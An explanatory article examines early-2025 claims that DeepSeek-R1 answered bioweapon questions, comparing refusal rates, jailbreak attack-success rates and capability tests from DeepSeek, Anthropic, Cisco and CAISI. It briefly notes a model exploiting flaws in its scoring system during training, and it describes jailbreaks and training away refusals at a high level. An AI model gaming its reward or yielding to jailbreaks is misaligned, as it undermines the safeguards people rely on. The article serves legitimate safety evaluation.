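# Early 2025 claims that DeepSeek-R1 supplied bioweapon and chemical-agent information

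## DeepSeek-R1 and what it means for a model to supply weapons information

DeepSeek-R1, or R1, is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Large language models are AI programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. R1 is also a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Within three weeks of the release, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, the *Wall Street Journal* and several security companies said that R1 gave out information on biological or chemical weapons that rival models withheld. Their tests differed a good deal, and so did what those tests could establish.

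### The release and the reaction

DeepSeek (2025) said in its release notice that R1 performed on par with o1, the reasoning model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Anyone could try R1 on DeepSeek's website the same day, and developers could build on it through a paid interface (an API). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) later told a US House committee, in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, that R1 drew wide attention as the first reasoning model the public could easily access.

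The model's cost drew as much notice as its quality. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million developing its model, a very small sum compared with American budgets. A peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's research paper later put the cost at about $300,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but that figure covers only the training that turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1.

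On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app on American iPhones, and technology shares fell. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, about $600 billion, which The Week's *Chinese AI chatbot's rise slams US tech stocks* called the biggest one-day loss ever for a public company. The first reports on R1's safety came out at the end of that week.

### The model and the app

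A language model consists of numerical parameters, called weights, that are learned during training. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and let customers use their models only through the developer's own servers. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. R1 is therefore an open-weight model. People can run it on their own machines, and DeepSeek cannot monitor that use or withdraw their copies.

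Few private users run the full model, however. Its 671 billion parameters make it too large for a consumer laptop, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*. DeepSeek also released six smaller "distilled" models. According to the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it made them by training other developers' open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The distilled models did not go through the last stage of R1's training, in which DeepSeek rewarded safe answers, so testing one of them is not the same as testing R1.

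The DeepSeek app came out on 10 January, before R1, and at first ran on an older DeepSeek model, V3. DeepSeek then added R1 as a mode named DeepThink, and a tester who left that mode off was testing V3. DeepSeek can also add filters to its own service that the downloadable weights lack. Meyer saw one in January 2025 when he asked the app about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The app began to type out an answer, then replaced it with a stock apology. A distilled model on his laptop answered the same question.

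Guo and colleagues describe a mechanism that would produce this effect. After each exchange, software checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to V3 with safety standards that prohibit, among other things, advice on making weapons or controlled biochemicals. V3 judges whether the answer breaks those standards, and if it does, the system can retract the answer. Someone who downloads R1 gets neither check. Guo and colleagues advise developers who offer R1 to the public to build a similar system.

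Anyone reporting that "DeepSeek" answered a dangerous question should therefore specify whether the tester used the app, the API, a copy on another company's servers or the bare weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran the weights itself for its September 2025 evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results describe the model without DeepSeek's filters.

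### How a model comes to refuse

After its first round of training, a model has learned to continue text but not to refuse requests, and it will continue dangerous text as readily as harmless text. Developers add refusals afterwards, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

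DeepSeek graded an intermediate model, R1-Zero, only on whether its answers were correct and in the right format, not on whether they were harmful. For R1 itself, the company added a safety score. Guo and colleagues collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained a separate model to tell the two apart. That model graded both the visible reasoning and the final reply in R1's answers to safety-related prompts. DeepSeek used these scores, along with similar ones for helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. The company kept this period short because with longer training the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring system instead of improving.

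Grading of this kind is less certain than grading mathematics, where a program can check the answer, because people disagree about what a good reply to a delicate question looks like. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* also raises this difficulty.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside academic study of R1's reasoning, found that the model gave harmful responses to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and called this unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. This does not really contradict DeepSeek's description, because R1 did have safety training and the disagreement is over how extensive it was.

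A model refuses only on the subjects where its training taught it to. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied R1's refusals on topics that are politically sensitive in China, and a model can be strict about those topics and lax about weapons. Training can also remove refusals. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training of a public model could compromise its built-in protections, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do that training.

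### Direct requests, jailbreaks and how testers score them

A direct request asks a harmful question plainly, while a jailbreak words it to trick a model into answering what it was trained to refuse. Schechner (2025) makes the same distinction in the *Wall Street Journal* report *DeepSeek Offers Bioweapon, Self-Harm Information*, writing that Western developers train their models to refuse direct requests and also try to harden them against trickery.

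Testers mostly score direct requests by the refusal rate, which is the share of test questions that a model declines to answer. The usual score for jailbreak tests is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak got an answer. The networking company Cisco, which tested R1 in January 2025, defined it as the percentage of harmful behaviours "for which jailbreaks were found". This score depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as on the model, so a vulnerable model can score low if the attack is weak.

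DeepSeek's own safety tests show how far these measures can diverge for a single model. Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English and put them to R1, first directly and then inside jailbreak wordings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the responses into unsafe answers, refusals, and safe answers that dealt with the question but warned of the risks. They ran the tests with and without the service's filters.

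| R1 in DeepSeek's own test | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Safe answers (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, direct requests | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Model alone, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| With filters, direct requests | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| With filters, jailbreaks | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

On direct requests, the model alone refused about one question in eighteen, yet only a quarter of its responses were unsafe. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model's output is harmful, because some questions can be answered safely. Jailbreaks more than tripled the share of unsafe answers, and adding filters reduced it to almost nothing. Testers could honestly report that R1 was nearly defenceless or that it blocked almost everything, depending on which of these conditions they measured. The questions covered topics ranging from discrimination to violent crime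 and family ethics, so the percentages don't show how often R1 supplies weapons information.

The choice of questions also affects outside tests. Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to compare how well models resist jailbreaks. HarmBench covers cybercrime and misinformation, but it also includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and Guo and colleagues attribute much of R1's poor score to those lyrics requests.

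Testers must also decide whether to count the reasoning R1 displays as part of its answer. On HarmBench, Guo and colleagues gave the unfiltered model a safety score of 58% with the reasoning hidden and 35% with it included. In many cases, the harmful material seems to have appeared in the reasoning but not in the final reply.

### Willingness, capability and uplift

All the scores above measure willingness, which is whether a model will answer a dangerous question. They don't show whether the answer is correct, or whether it contains anything that a library or search engine would not supply just as easily. Those are questions of capability, and testers need an expert to mark the answers. Uplift is how much further a person gets towards a weapon with the model than with other sources alone. To measure it, experimenters give two groups the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous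 one, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets.

Refusal rate, accuracy and uplift can differ in how dangerous they make a model look, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to reveal how stage magicians do their tricks. A tester asks 20 questions about famous illusions and the chatbot answers every one, so its refusal rate is zero and the tester reports that it has no safeguards. A professional magician then checks the answers and finds that 16 are wrong and that three of the four correct ones appear in any beginner's book. A rival chatbot refuses ten of the questions and gets nine of the other ten right. The rival is much safer by refusal rate, but it has revealed more than twice as many secrets. Amateurs who spend a week with the first chatbot might even learn less than amateurs who had only the library, because they would lose days on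 the 16 wrong answers, in which case the chatbot would have given them no uplift.

The example shows that a refusal rate cannot establish whether R1's answers were correct, though it doesn't imply that they were wrong. The early claims about R1 rested largely on whether it answered. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, was careful on this point. The episode summary in Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, lists DeepSeek's "willingness to generate information about bioweapons" among its subjects. Schechner's headline uses the word "offer" to describe DeepSeek providing bioweapon information, which a reader could easily take to mean working instructions.

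There is some evidence on capability, but it is mixed. In their ethics statement, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek warn that R1's stronger reasoning lets a jailbroken model give dangerous plans "with better operational feasibility and executability", but they give no measurements to support this. Clark's testimony covers willingness and capability separately. R1 rarely refused questions about biological weapons, but on most of Anthropic's biological tests it did no better than Anthropic's older models. Clark reported no trial comparing people working with and without R1, so the testimony does not measure uplift.

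R1's willingness to answer matters more for someone with only the app, for whom a refusal is a real obstacle. A group with servers and engineers can download the weights and train the refusals away, so R1's capability limits what it can get. Open weights therefore make it more important to know whether R1's answers are correct and useful, which is harder to test in public than whether it refuses.

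### Timeline

All the tests in this list concern R1 or R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in late May 2025. DeepSeek has since replaced both. CAISI evaluated the company's V4 in 2026, and NIST described V4 as the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested up to then.

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights.
- 31 January: The security company Enkrypt AI reports that R1 was over three times as likely as two American models to produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content, according to Davies, in *'Harmful and toxic output'*. Cisco reports a 100% attack success rate, which Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, brings to a wider public two days later.
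- 5 February: *ChinaTalk* carries the interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. R1, he says, had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating bioweapons information, in the words that TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quotes.
- 8 to 10 February: The *Wall Street Journal* publishes Schechner's test, and the Indian newspaper *Mint* reprints it.
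- March, June and September: Anthropic describes its own tests in submissions to the US government, among them Clark's testimony of 25 June.
- 30 September: CAISI publishes its evaluation. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

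## Dario Amodei's statement of February 2025

Dario Amodei made his claim about DeepSeek near the end of a long interview that was mostly about American limits on chip exports to China. According to *ChinaTalk*'s transcript, he made it after Jordan Schneider asked, without mentioning weapons, whether he wanted to say anything to DeepSeek.

### The exchange

Amodei said that DeepSeek's staff seemed to be talented engineers and urged them to take seriously the risk of AI systems acting on their own, though his example was about people misusing AI. He said Anthropic has national security tests for whether a model can supply bioweapons information that can't be found on Google or is hard to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's result was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because nothing at all blocked the model from generating "this information".

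Amodei immediately qualified the claim: "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." But he said that AI was improving exponentially and that "later this year, perhaps next year, they might be". He hoped above all that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States. If they stayed where they were, he hoped they would take the risks seriously.

With that caveat, the statement is mainly a warning about DeepSeek's habits. Amodei was asking the company to build safeguards before its models became dangerous, and he did not claim that R1 had already enabled anyone to make a weapon. This fits what he said about open weights earlier in the interview. He argued that releasing a model is no cause for concern if it is not very powerful, but he would not want a very powerful one to reach China by theft or by release. On this view, the danger was that DeepSeek might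 release a stronger successor in the same way.

One objection to drawing the line there is that a published model can change after release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, note that open models are likely to gain significantly from later enhancements. A model too weak to be dangerous at release could therefore become more useful to an attacker.

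Amodei's view of the models of the time was common. A researcher who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI wrote in Lawfare that testing teams at leading Western companies had judged earlier models too weak to cause extreme harm. The researcher warned that the world could no longer count on this, and asked what would happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available.

Anthropic's assessments of its own models soon moved in the direction Amodei had forecast. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. By 2026 these protections were routine, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same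 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. These decisions are not direct evidence about R1, and Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger in Opus 4 did not show that the danger existed.

### Two readings of the claim

Amodei described a test of capability that measures whether a model can supply hard-to-find information. He had set much the same standard in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making bioweapons involve "knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). But he reported that DeepSeek's model had no blocks, which concerns its willingness to answer.

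If Amodei meant willingness to answer, "worst" means the lowest refusal rate. DeepSeek's model would have declined none of Anthropic's questions, while nearly every other model declined some. That would be good evidence that DeepSeek's safety training on this subject was limited, and DeepSeek could respond with more training or a filter on its own service. Nobody could tell from the result whether the model knew anything dangerous.

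If Amodei instead meant capability, he was claiming that DeepSeek-R1 gave correct information that is hard to find, and more of it than other models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a much more serious claim, and extra refusal training would not adequately address it for an open-weight model.

The caveat does not make clear which he meant. A model can answer many questions about weapons correctly and still be of little practical use to someone trying to build one. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done better than specialists on about half of a set of bioweapons questions, but judged the model well short of the company's danger threshold.

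Amodei's wording suggests that he was describing the model's failure to refuse, since he said it did worst "in that" it had no blocks. Anthropic's later evidence to the US government supports this reading, because R1 rarely refused but mostly scored no higher than older Claude models. However, the phrase "this information" suggests that the model did produce the hard-to-find material. The technology news site TechCrunch read it that way. Its report, which appears in Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’*, attributes to Amodei the claim that DeepSeek "generated rare information about bioweapons". Readers of that sentence would reasonably conclude that someone had checked the answers and found them both right and rare, which Amodei had not said.

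### What Anthropic did not disclose

Amodei did not specify which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or give technical details, and neither company answered TechCrunch's requests for comment, according to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*. Such omissions are understandable in an interview, but Anthropic published nothing alongside it to supply the missing details, several of which affect what the claim means.

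- Which model Anthropic tested. Amodei spoke of "the DeepSeek models" and then of "the DeepSeek model". V3, R1 and the distilled models differ in their safety training, and only Anthropic's later submissions named R1.
- How Anthropic reached it. A complete absence of blocks would be more surprising in the app, with its filters, than in the bare weights.
- How many questions it asked, and whether it asked them plainly or used jailbreaks. Imagine a model that declines a quarter of such questions. It would still answer ten in a row about once in 18 tries, but it would almost never answer a hundred in a row.
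- Who wrote the questions and who graded the answers. The graders' expertise matters most if the claim was about capability.
- Which other models it compared. Coming last among closed American models with heavy safety training is less remarkable than coming last in a group that includes other open-weight models.
- Any number at all. Amodei gave no refusal rate, no accuracy score and no margin between DeepSeek's model and the next worst.

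The format of a test can also change how models rank. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. When the test's designers required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

### How Anthropic tests for biological risk

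The closest public description of the tests Amodei mentioned appeared on 24 February 2025 in the biological-risk chapter of Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a safety report on a new model. The chapter does not mention DeepSeek, and Anthropic did not say that DeepSeek's model had taken the same tests. Anthropic had expanded the set for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and R1, which handles only text, could not have taken the questions that include images.

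Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A model that can do so reaches Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The company concentrated on biology and relied on partners to assess the other three risks, running no chemical tests of its own. Amodei's claim about DeepSeek concerned only biological weapons.

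| Test | How it works | Who or what sets the mark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Participants spend up to 12 hours over two days drafting a plan to acquire a weapon, some with the internet only and some with Claude as well | The consultancy Deloitte grades the plans with a detailed rubric | Average score rose from 24% to 50% among outsiders and from 27% to 57% among Anthropic staff |
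| Expert red-teaming | Specialists question the model over three days | The specialists write an assessment, with no fixed pass mark | Sometimes better than its predecessor, but still made critical errors |
| Long virology tasks | The model works through 13 subtasks using software tools | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% points to it | 69.7% |
| Virology questions with images | The model must select every correct option and no wrong one | Human experts' scores on part of the test | Above the human baseline |
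| Bioweapons knowledge questions | The model answers 33 questions written by experts | Outside experts grade by hand and compare the answers with people's | Better than specialists on 17 |
| Laboratory skills | The model takes four sets of multiple-choice questions from a public test | Human scores on the same sets | Slightly above its predecessor |

The 33 knowledge questions come closest to what Amodei described. In summer 2024, Anthropic collected answers from novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and specialists with doctorates in it. Outside experts graded Claude's answers by hand, using a separate marking guide for each question. Anthropic set its alarm level at the model matching or beating the specialists on 27 questions. It cautioned that hand grading made the scores somewhat variable.

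The uplift trial tests danger more directly because it measures what people achieve with the model. Participants with Claude scored about 2.1 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. Nobody in either group produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. The trial also ended with a written plan, so it left out the laboratory skill and materials that a real attempt would need.

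These tests are not designed to check whether a model has blocks. Where it could, Anthropic used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. Amodei's comparison with "basically any model" therefore cannot have included these versions of Claude, because they are built to have as few blocks as possible.

Anthropic measures refusals separately. One of its methods sorts replies into four groups: helpful answers, appropriate refusals, unnecessary refusals, and answers that break its rules. On one internal set of harmful and borderline requests, 0.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies broke the rules and about 64% were refusals, roughly a fifth of which Anthropic counted as unnecessary.

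Amodei's statement may have mixed the two measures because of how the biological tests were designed. If Anthropic put its capability questions to DeepSeek's model as released, it could have expected refusals and met none. "No blocks" would then be a side observation from a capability test. The main result would be how many answers were correct and how they compared with answers from other models and human specialists, which Amodei left out. This is an inference, since Anthropic did not describe the procedure in February.

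### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons not to publish the questions. A list of the steps experts consider hard in making a weapon is useful to someone who wants to make one, and the marking guides would be more useful still. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) also warns of attention hazards, where a report gives people the idea of a misuse they had not considered. It proposes separating what companies publish, what they share only with trusted experts, and what they keep private. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may accidentally train on questions that are online, and later models can then score well from memory.

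The argument is stronger for an open-weight model. If Anthropic had published questions that R1 answered correctly, anyone with a copy of the model could have asked it the same questions, and DeepSeek could not have patched those copies.

However, secrecy meant that outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's test or tell which interpretation of the claim was right, and DeepSeek could not learn what it was supposed to fix. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need thorough documentation to avoid both too much caution and too little. A vague warning about R1 could lead to either error, depending on whether people believed it.

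The reasons for hiding the questions do not apply to most of the missing details, which would not help anyone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state how many questions a test has, what form the answers take and how they are scored. They also ask for the graders' qualifications and how often they agreed, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and human scores for comparison. If refusals affected a test, they want the company to disclose how much, for instance by giving the number of questions on which the model refused. That number would have resolved much of the uncertainty about DeepSeek's "blocks".

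McCaslin and colleagues published their standard six months after the interview and wrote it for formal reports, so it would be unfair to fault Amodei for not following it. Anthropic's own practice is a fairer comparison. Nineteen days after the interview, the company published the number of knowledge questions, the type of grader, the alarm level and Claude's score. It withheld some other thresholds and results as too sensitive, but evidently considered these details safe to publish. Stating the same facts about DeepSeek's model would have taken two sentences.

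Such details would still have left some questions open. Reed and colleagues examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which used a 33-question test of the same name, and found the results hard to interpret. They could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or reasoning and planning, or whether a broad summary would earn as much credit as a detailed technical answer. They recommend publishing one example with the dangerous parts redacted. If even that would reveal too much, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Anthropic already shared its full assessments of Claude with outside testers, but Amodei did not mention any outside body that had checked the DeepSeek results.

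## The figures Anthropic later gave the US government

Amodei gave no figures in February 2025. Over the next seven months, Anthropic gave some to the US government in a submission to the White House, testimony to a House committee and written answers to its members. According to these documents, DeepSeek's models refused questions about biological weapons much less often than Claude did, and were much worse than Claude at most of the biological work Anthropic tested.

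### The March submission

On 6 March, a month after the interview, Anthropic responded to a White House request for ideas on a national plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that R1 "complied with answering most biological weaponization questions", even when their wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic also wrote, in the same sentence, that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities".

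This wording separates willingness from capability, which Amodei had treated as one. It is also a slightly weaker claim about willingness, because it says the model answered most questions, whereas Amodei had reported no blocks at all. Anthropic gave no number for "most". It described the tests only as "early model evaluations" and did not say whether they were the ones Amodei had in mind.

One paragraph earlier, Anthropic had written that its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the US and British governments' AI safety institutes had confirmed this. It mentioned no outside check of its result for R1. By Anthropic's account, Claude was more capable than R1 but better guarded.

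Anthropic presented R1 as a reason for the government to build its own capacity to test new models quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reported that Anthropic was worried about R1's willingness to give information on biological weapons but did not consider it an immediate threat. OpenAI's response to the same request emphasised the Chinese government's power over DeepSeek, and Google's did not mention DeepSeek.

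### The refusal test in Clark's testimony

The first figures came on 25 June, in an addendum to written testimony by Anthropic's co-founder to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Clark (2025) wrote in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* that Anthropic had assessed both the original R1 and the updated R1-0528, but he gave refusal counts only for the update.

Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization to R1-0528 and Claude 4 models. Experts had rated the questions as concerning. Clark reported two counts for Claude without saying which was for Claude Opus 4 and which was for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

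| Model | Refused | Did not refuse | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 7% to 36% |
| Claude 4 model with more refusals | 13 | 11 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Claude 4 model with fewer refusals | 12 | 12 | 50% | 31% to 69% |

The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which are not from Clark. They are a standard way to estimate how far a percentage from a small sample might be from the true one. The calculation treats the 24 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. With so few questions, each interval is wide, and the one for R1-0528 slightly overlaps both of Claude's.

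Intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test is a more direct way to assess the difference. It gives the probability (p) that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if both models were equally likely to refuse. For 4 refusals against 13, p ≈ 0.015, and for 4 against 12, p ≈ 0.03. Researchers conventionally treat anything under 0.05 as unlikely to be chance.

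Fisher's test also assumes that each model got a separate set of questions, but Anthropic gave them all the same ones. A more suitable test, McNemar's, uses only the questions that one model refused and the other did not. Clark did not report which questions those were, but his totals limit the possibilities. If the Claude model with 13 refusals refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused, it also refused nine that R1-0528 answered, and R1-0528 refused none that Claude answered. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If the two models refused entirely different questions, the split is 13 to 4, and the probability is about 5%. For the Claude model with 12 refusals, the probability ranges from 0.8% to about 8%.

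Substantial overlap is more plausible than none, because a model that seldom refuses will presumably still refuse the most blatant questions, as would a stricter model. So the gap is probably real.

The size of the difference is much less certain. R1-0528's 4 refusals and Claude's 13 are 37.5 percentage points apart, but combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of about 10 to 58 points. At the low end, R1-0528 would be only a little more permissive than Claude, while at the high end Claude would refuse most of the questions that R1-0528 answers.

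Statistics of this kind also can't correct for how Anthropic selected the questions. Another set of 24, on other topics or with blunter wording, might give a larger or smaller gap. A model's answers also vary between attempts, and Clark did not say whether Anthropic asked each question more than once.

### Why Claude answered about half

Readers who know Claude as a cautious model may find 12 or 13 refusals out of 24 surprisingly few. In May 2025, a month before Clark's testimony, Anthropic published a system card reporting that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave harmless responses to more than 98% of requests that clearly broke the company's rules, including some about bioweapons.

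The two results are compatible because the tests used different questions and counted different outcomes. The system card's test used tens of thousands of simple prompts across many subjects and counted both safe answers and refusals as successes. Clark used 24 expert-level questions and counted only refusals. In a separate test of ambiguous requests, Anthropic found that the Claude 4 models more often gave high-level information, whereas their predecessor more often refused outright. Claude may have given similar high-level answers to some of the 11 or 12 questions it did not refuse.

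The same caveat applies to R1-0528. A response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and Clark did not say how many of the twenty non-refusals contained anything an attacker could use. In DeepSeek's own, broader tests, R1 had seldom refused direct requests but had mostly answered them safely.

Clark wrote that the R1 models rarely refused questions about biological weapons "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent", the point Anthropic had made in March. He did not say whether the 24 questions were worded that way. If they were, Claude answered about a dozen openly malicious questions from weapons experts, which would be hard to reconcile with its 98% score. More likely, many looked like technical questions that a legitimate researcher might also ask. In that case, the test shows how models treat ambiguous requests, and R1-0528's compliance is less startling than Clark's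 mention of malicious intent suggests.

### What the R1 models could do

Clark's addendum also gave capability results, which Amodei had left out. Anthropic scored the models out of 100 on tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | about 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 |
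| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1, scored about three times as high. DeepSeek's R1-0528 update, released four months after R1, closed little of the gap. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, according to Clark, R1-0528 scored about the same as or lower than Anthropic's October 2024 model.

Across all the national security tests he described, Clark put both R1 models about six months behind the American frontier when they were released. The update, R1-0528, improved most in coding. It succeeded about 40% of the time on one hacking challenge that the original R1 had never solved, but showed no comparable improvement in biology.

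The R1 models seldom refused, so refusals can't explain their low pathogen scores, but the test conditions might explain part of them. When Anthropic tests its own models on long biological tasks, it gives them software tools and improves its instructions by studying where the models fail. Clark did not say whether Anthropic did the same for DeepSeek's models. If it did not, R1 may be somewhat more capable than a score of 17 suggests, though better preparation would have to add more than 60 points to close the gap.

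The scores Clark gave for Claude are difficult to match with Anthropic's own publications. In February, Anthropic had reported 69.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a long virology task, while Clark's figure was "about 50". The May system card lists 55% and 63.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on two virology tasks, while Clark's figure was "over 80". Clark was reporting a total for a set of tests, so the mix of tasks or the scoring may have differed.

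Clark may also have attached a score to the wrong model, because the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on the first of those virology tasks. A score above 80% on these tasks points to ASL-3, but Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its level of concern and released it without ASL-3 protections, so Clark's "over 80" presumably belongs to a different scale or model. This doesn't change R1's position, since every published score for these Claude models is at least twice the 22 that Clark gave for R1-0528.

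### The hardest questions

Clark reported that on the hardest subset of questions from one evaluation about biological weaponization, both the Claude and the R1 models outperformed human experts, and that R1 outperformed the newest Claude models. He called this "an interesting exception to the general trend".

Of everything Anthropic has disclosed, this comes closest to supporting the stronger reading of Amodei's claim, that DeepSeek's model could supply dangerous information that is hard to find. R1 outscored both specialists and its American rivals on the hardest weaponization questions, which requires more than a lack of refusals. Elsewhere in the same addendum, Clark wrote that Anthropic would consider a model's capabilities worthy of national security attention if it outscored frontier American models on these evaluations. He presumably meant whole evaluations, but R1 did outscore the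 American models on this subset.

The exception is hard to assess because Clark did not name the evaluation or give the scores or the number of questions in the subset. If the source was Anthropic's set of 33 bioweapons knowledge questions, the hardest subset may have contained only a handful. Anthropic also warned in May that this test had low reliability because it was graded by hand. In its February system card, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts on 17 questions, but in its May card it reported 18 for the same model.

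Refusals could also have lowered Claude's scores. Anthropic does not always remove Claude's safeguards for capability tests. On one virology task, the released version of Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of the work, so Anthropic used a version without safeguards for that part. If the newest Claude models refused some of the hardest weaponization questions and Anthropic marked those refusals as failures, R1 could have scored higher just because it refused fewer questions. It is unclear from Clark's account whether this happened.

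Even taken at face value, the exception concerns answering questions. R1 did badly on the pathogen tests, which involved extended work such as designing genetic sequences. Someone trying to build a weapon would need help with both.

### What Clark told the committee in person

Clark's spoken evidence was less careful than his addendum. He told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek's systems "exhibit the same risks" as Anthropic's but lack the measures that Anthropic and others use to reduce them (hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The pathogen tests in his addendum showed large differences in risk between the two companies' systems.

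Later Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed members how Claude and DeepSeek had replied to a request for a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude had refused, while DeepSeek had complied. Clark agreed that this was unacceptable. He said DeepSeek tests its models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that".

Clark's written evidence does not support such an absolute statement. R1-0528 refused four of Anthropic's 24 questions, which were about biological weapons rather than party doctrine. DeepSeek also said it had rewarded safe answers when it trained R1. In his prepared remarks, Clark had been more cautious, saying only that the main evidence of intervention Anthropic saw was in making the systems conform to party doctrine, which leaves room for weaker measures elsewhere.

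### The September answers

Anthropic submitted replies on 10 September to written questions that members of Congress had sent after a hearing. In these replies, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) repeated the counts of 4, 13 and 12 and gave Anthropic's clearest assessment of the danger up to that point. He wrote that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks", though they frequently complied with harmful requests.

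He also said that, compared with American models, the original R1 had "rarely refused" questions relevant to dangerous national security issues. It competed well with them in mathematics but lagged on a test of scientific understanding, which fits its weak results in biology. He wrote that R1-0528 performed comparably to the original on the biodefence tests.

Clark was answering a question from Haley Stevens, a Democratic representative from Michigan. She wrote that R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, whereas American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark's figures contradict her claim about Claude, because the two Claude models refused only 54% and 50% of the questions. He did not point this out in his reply, so a hurried reader could take the figures as confirmation.

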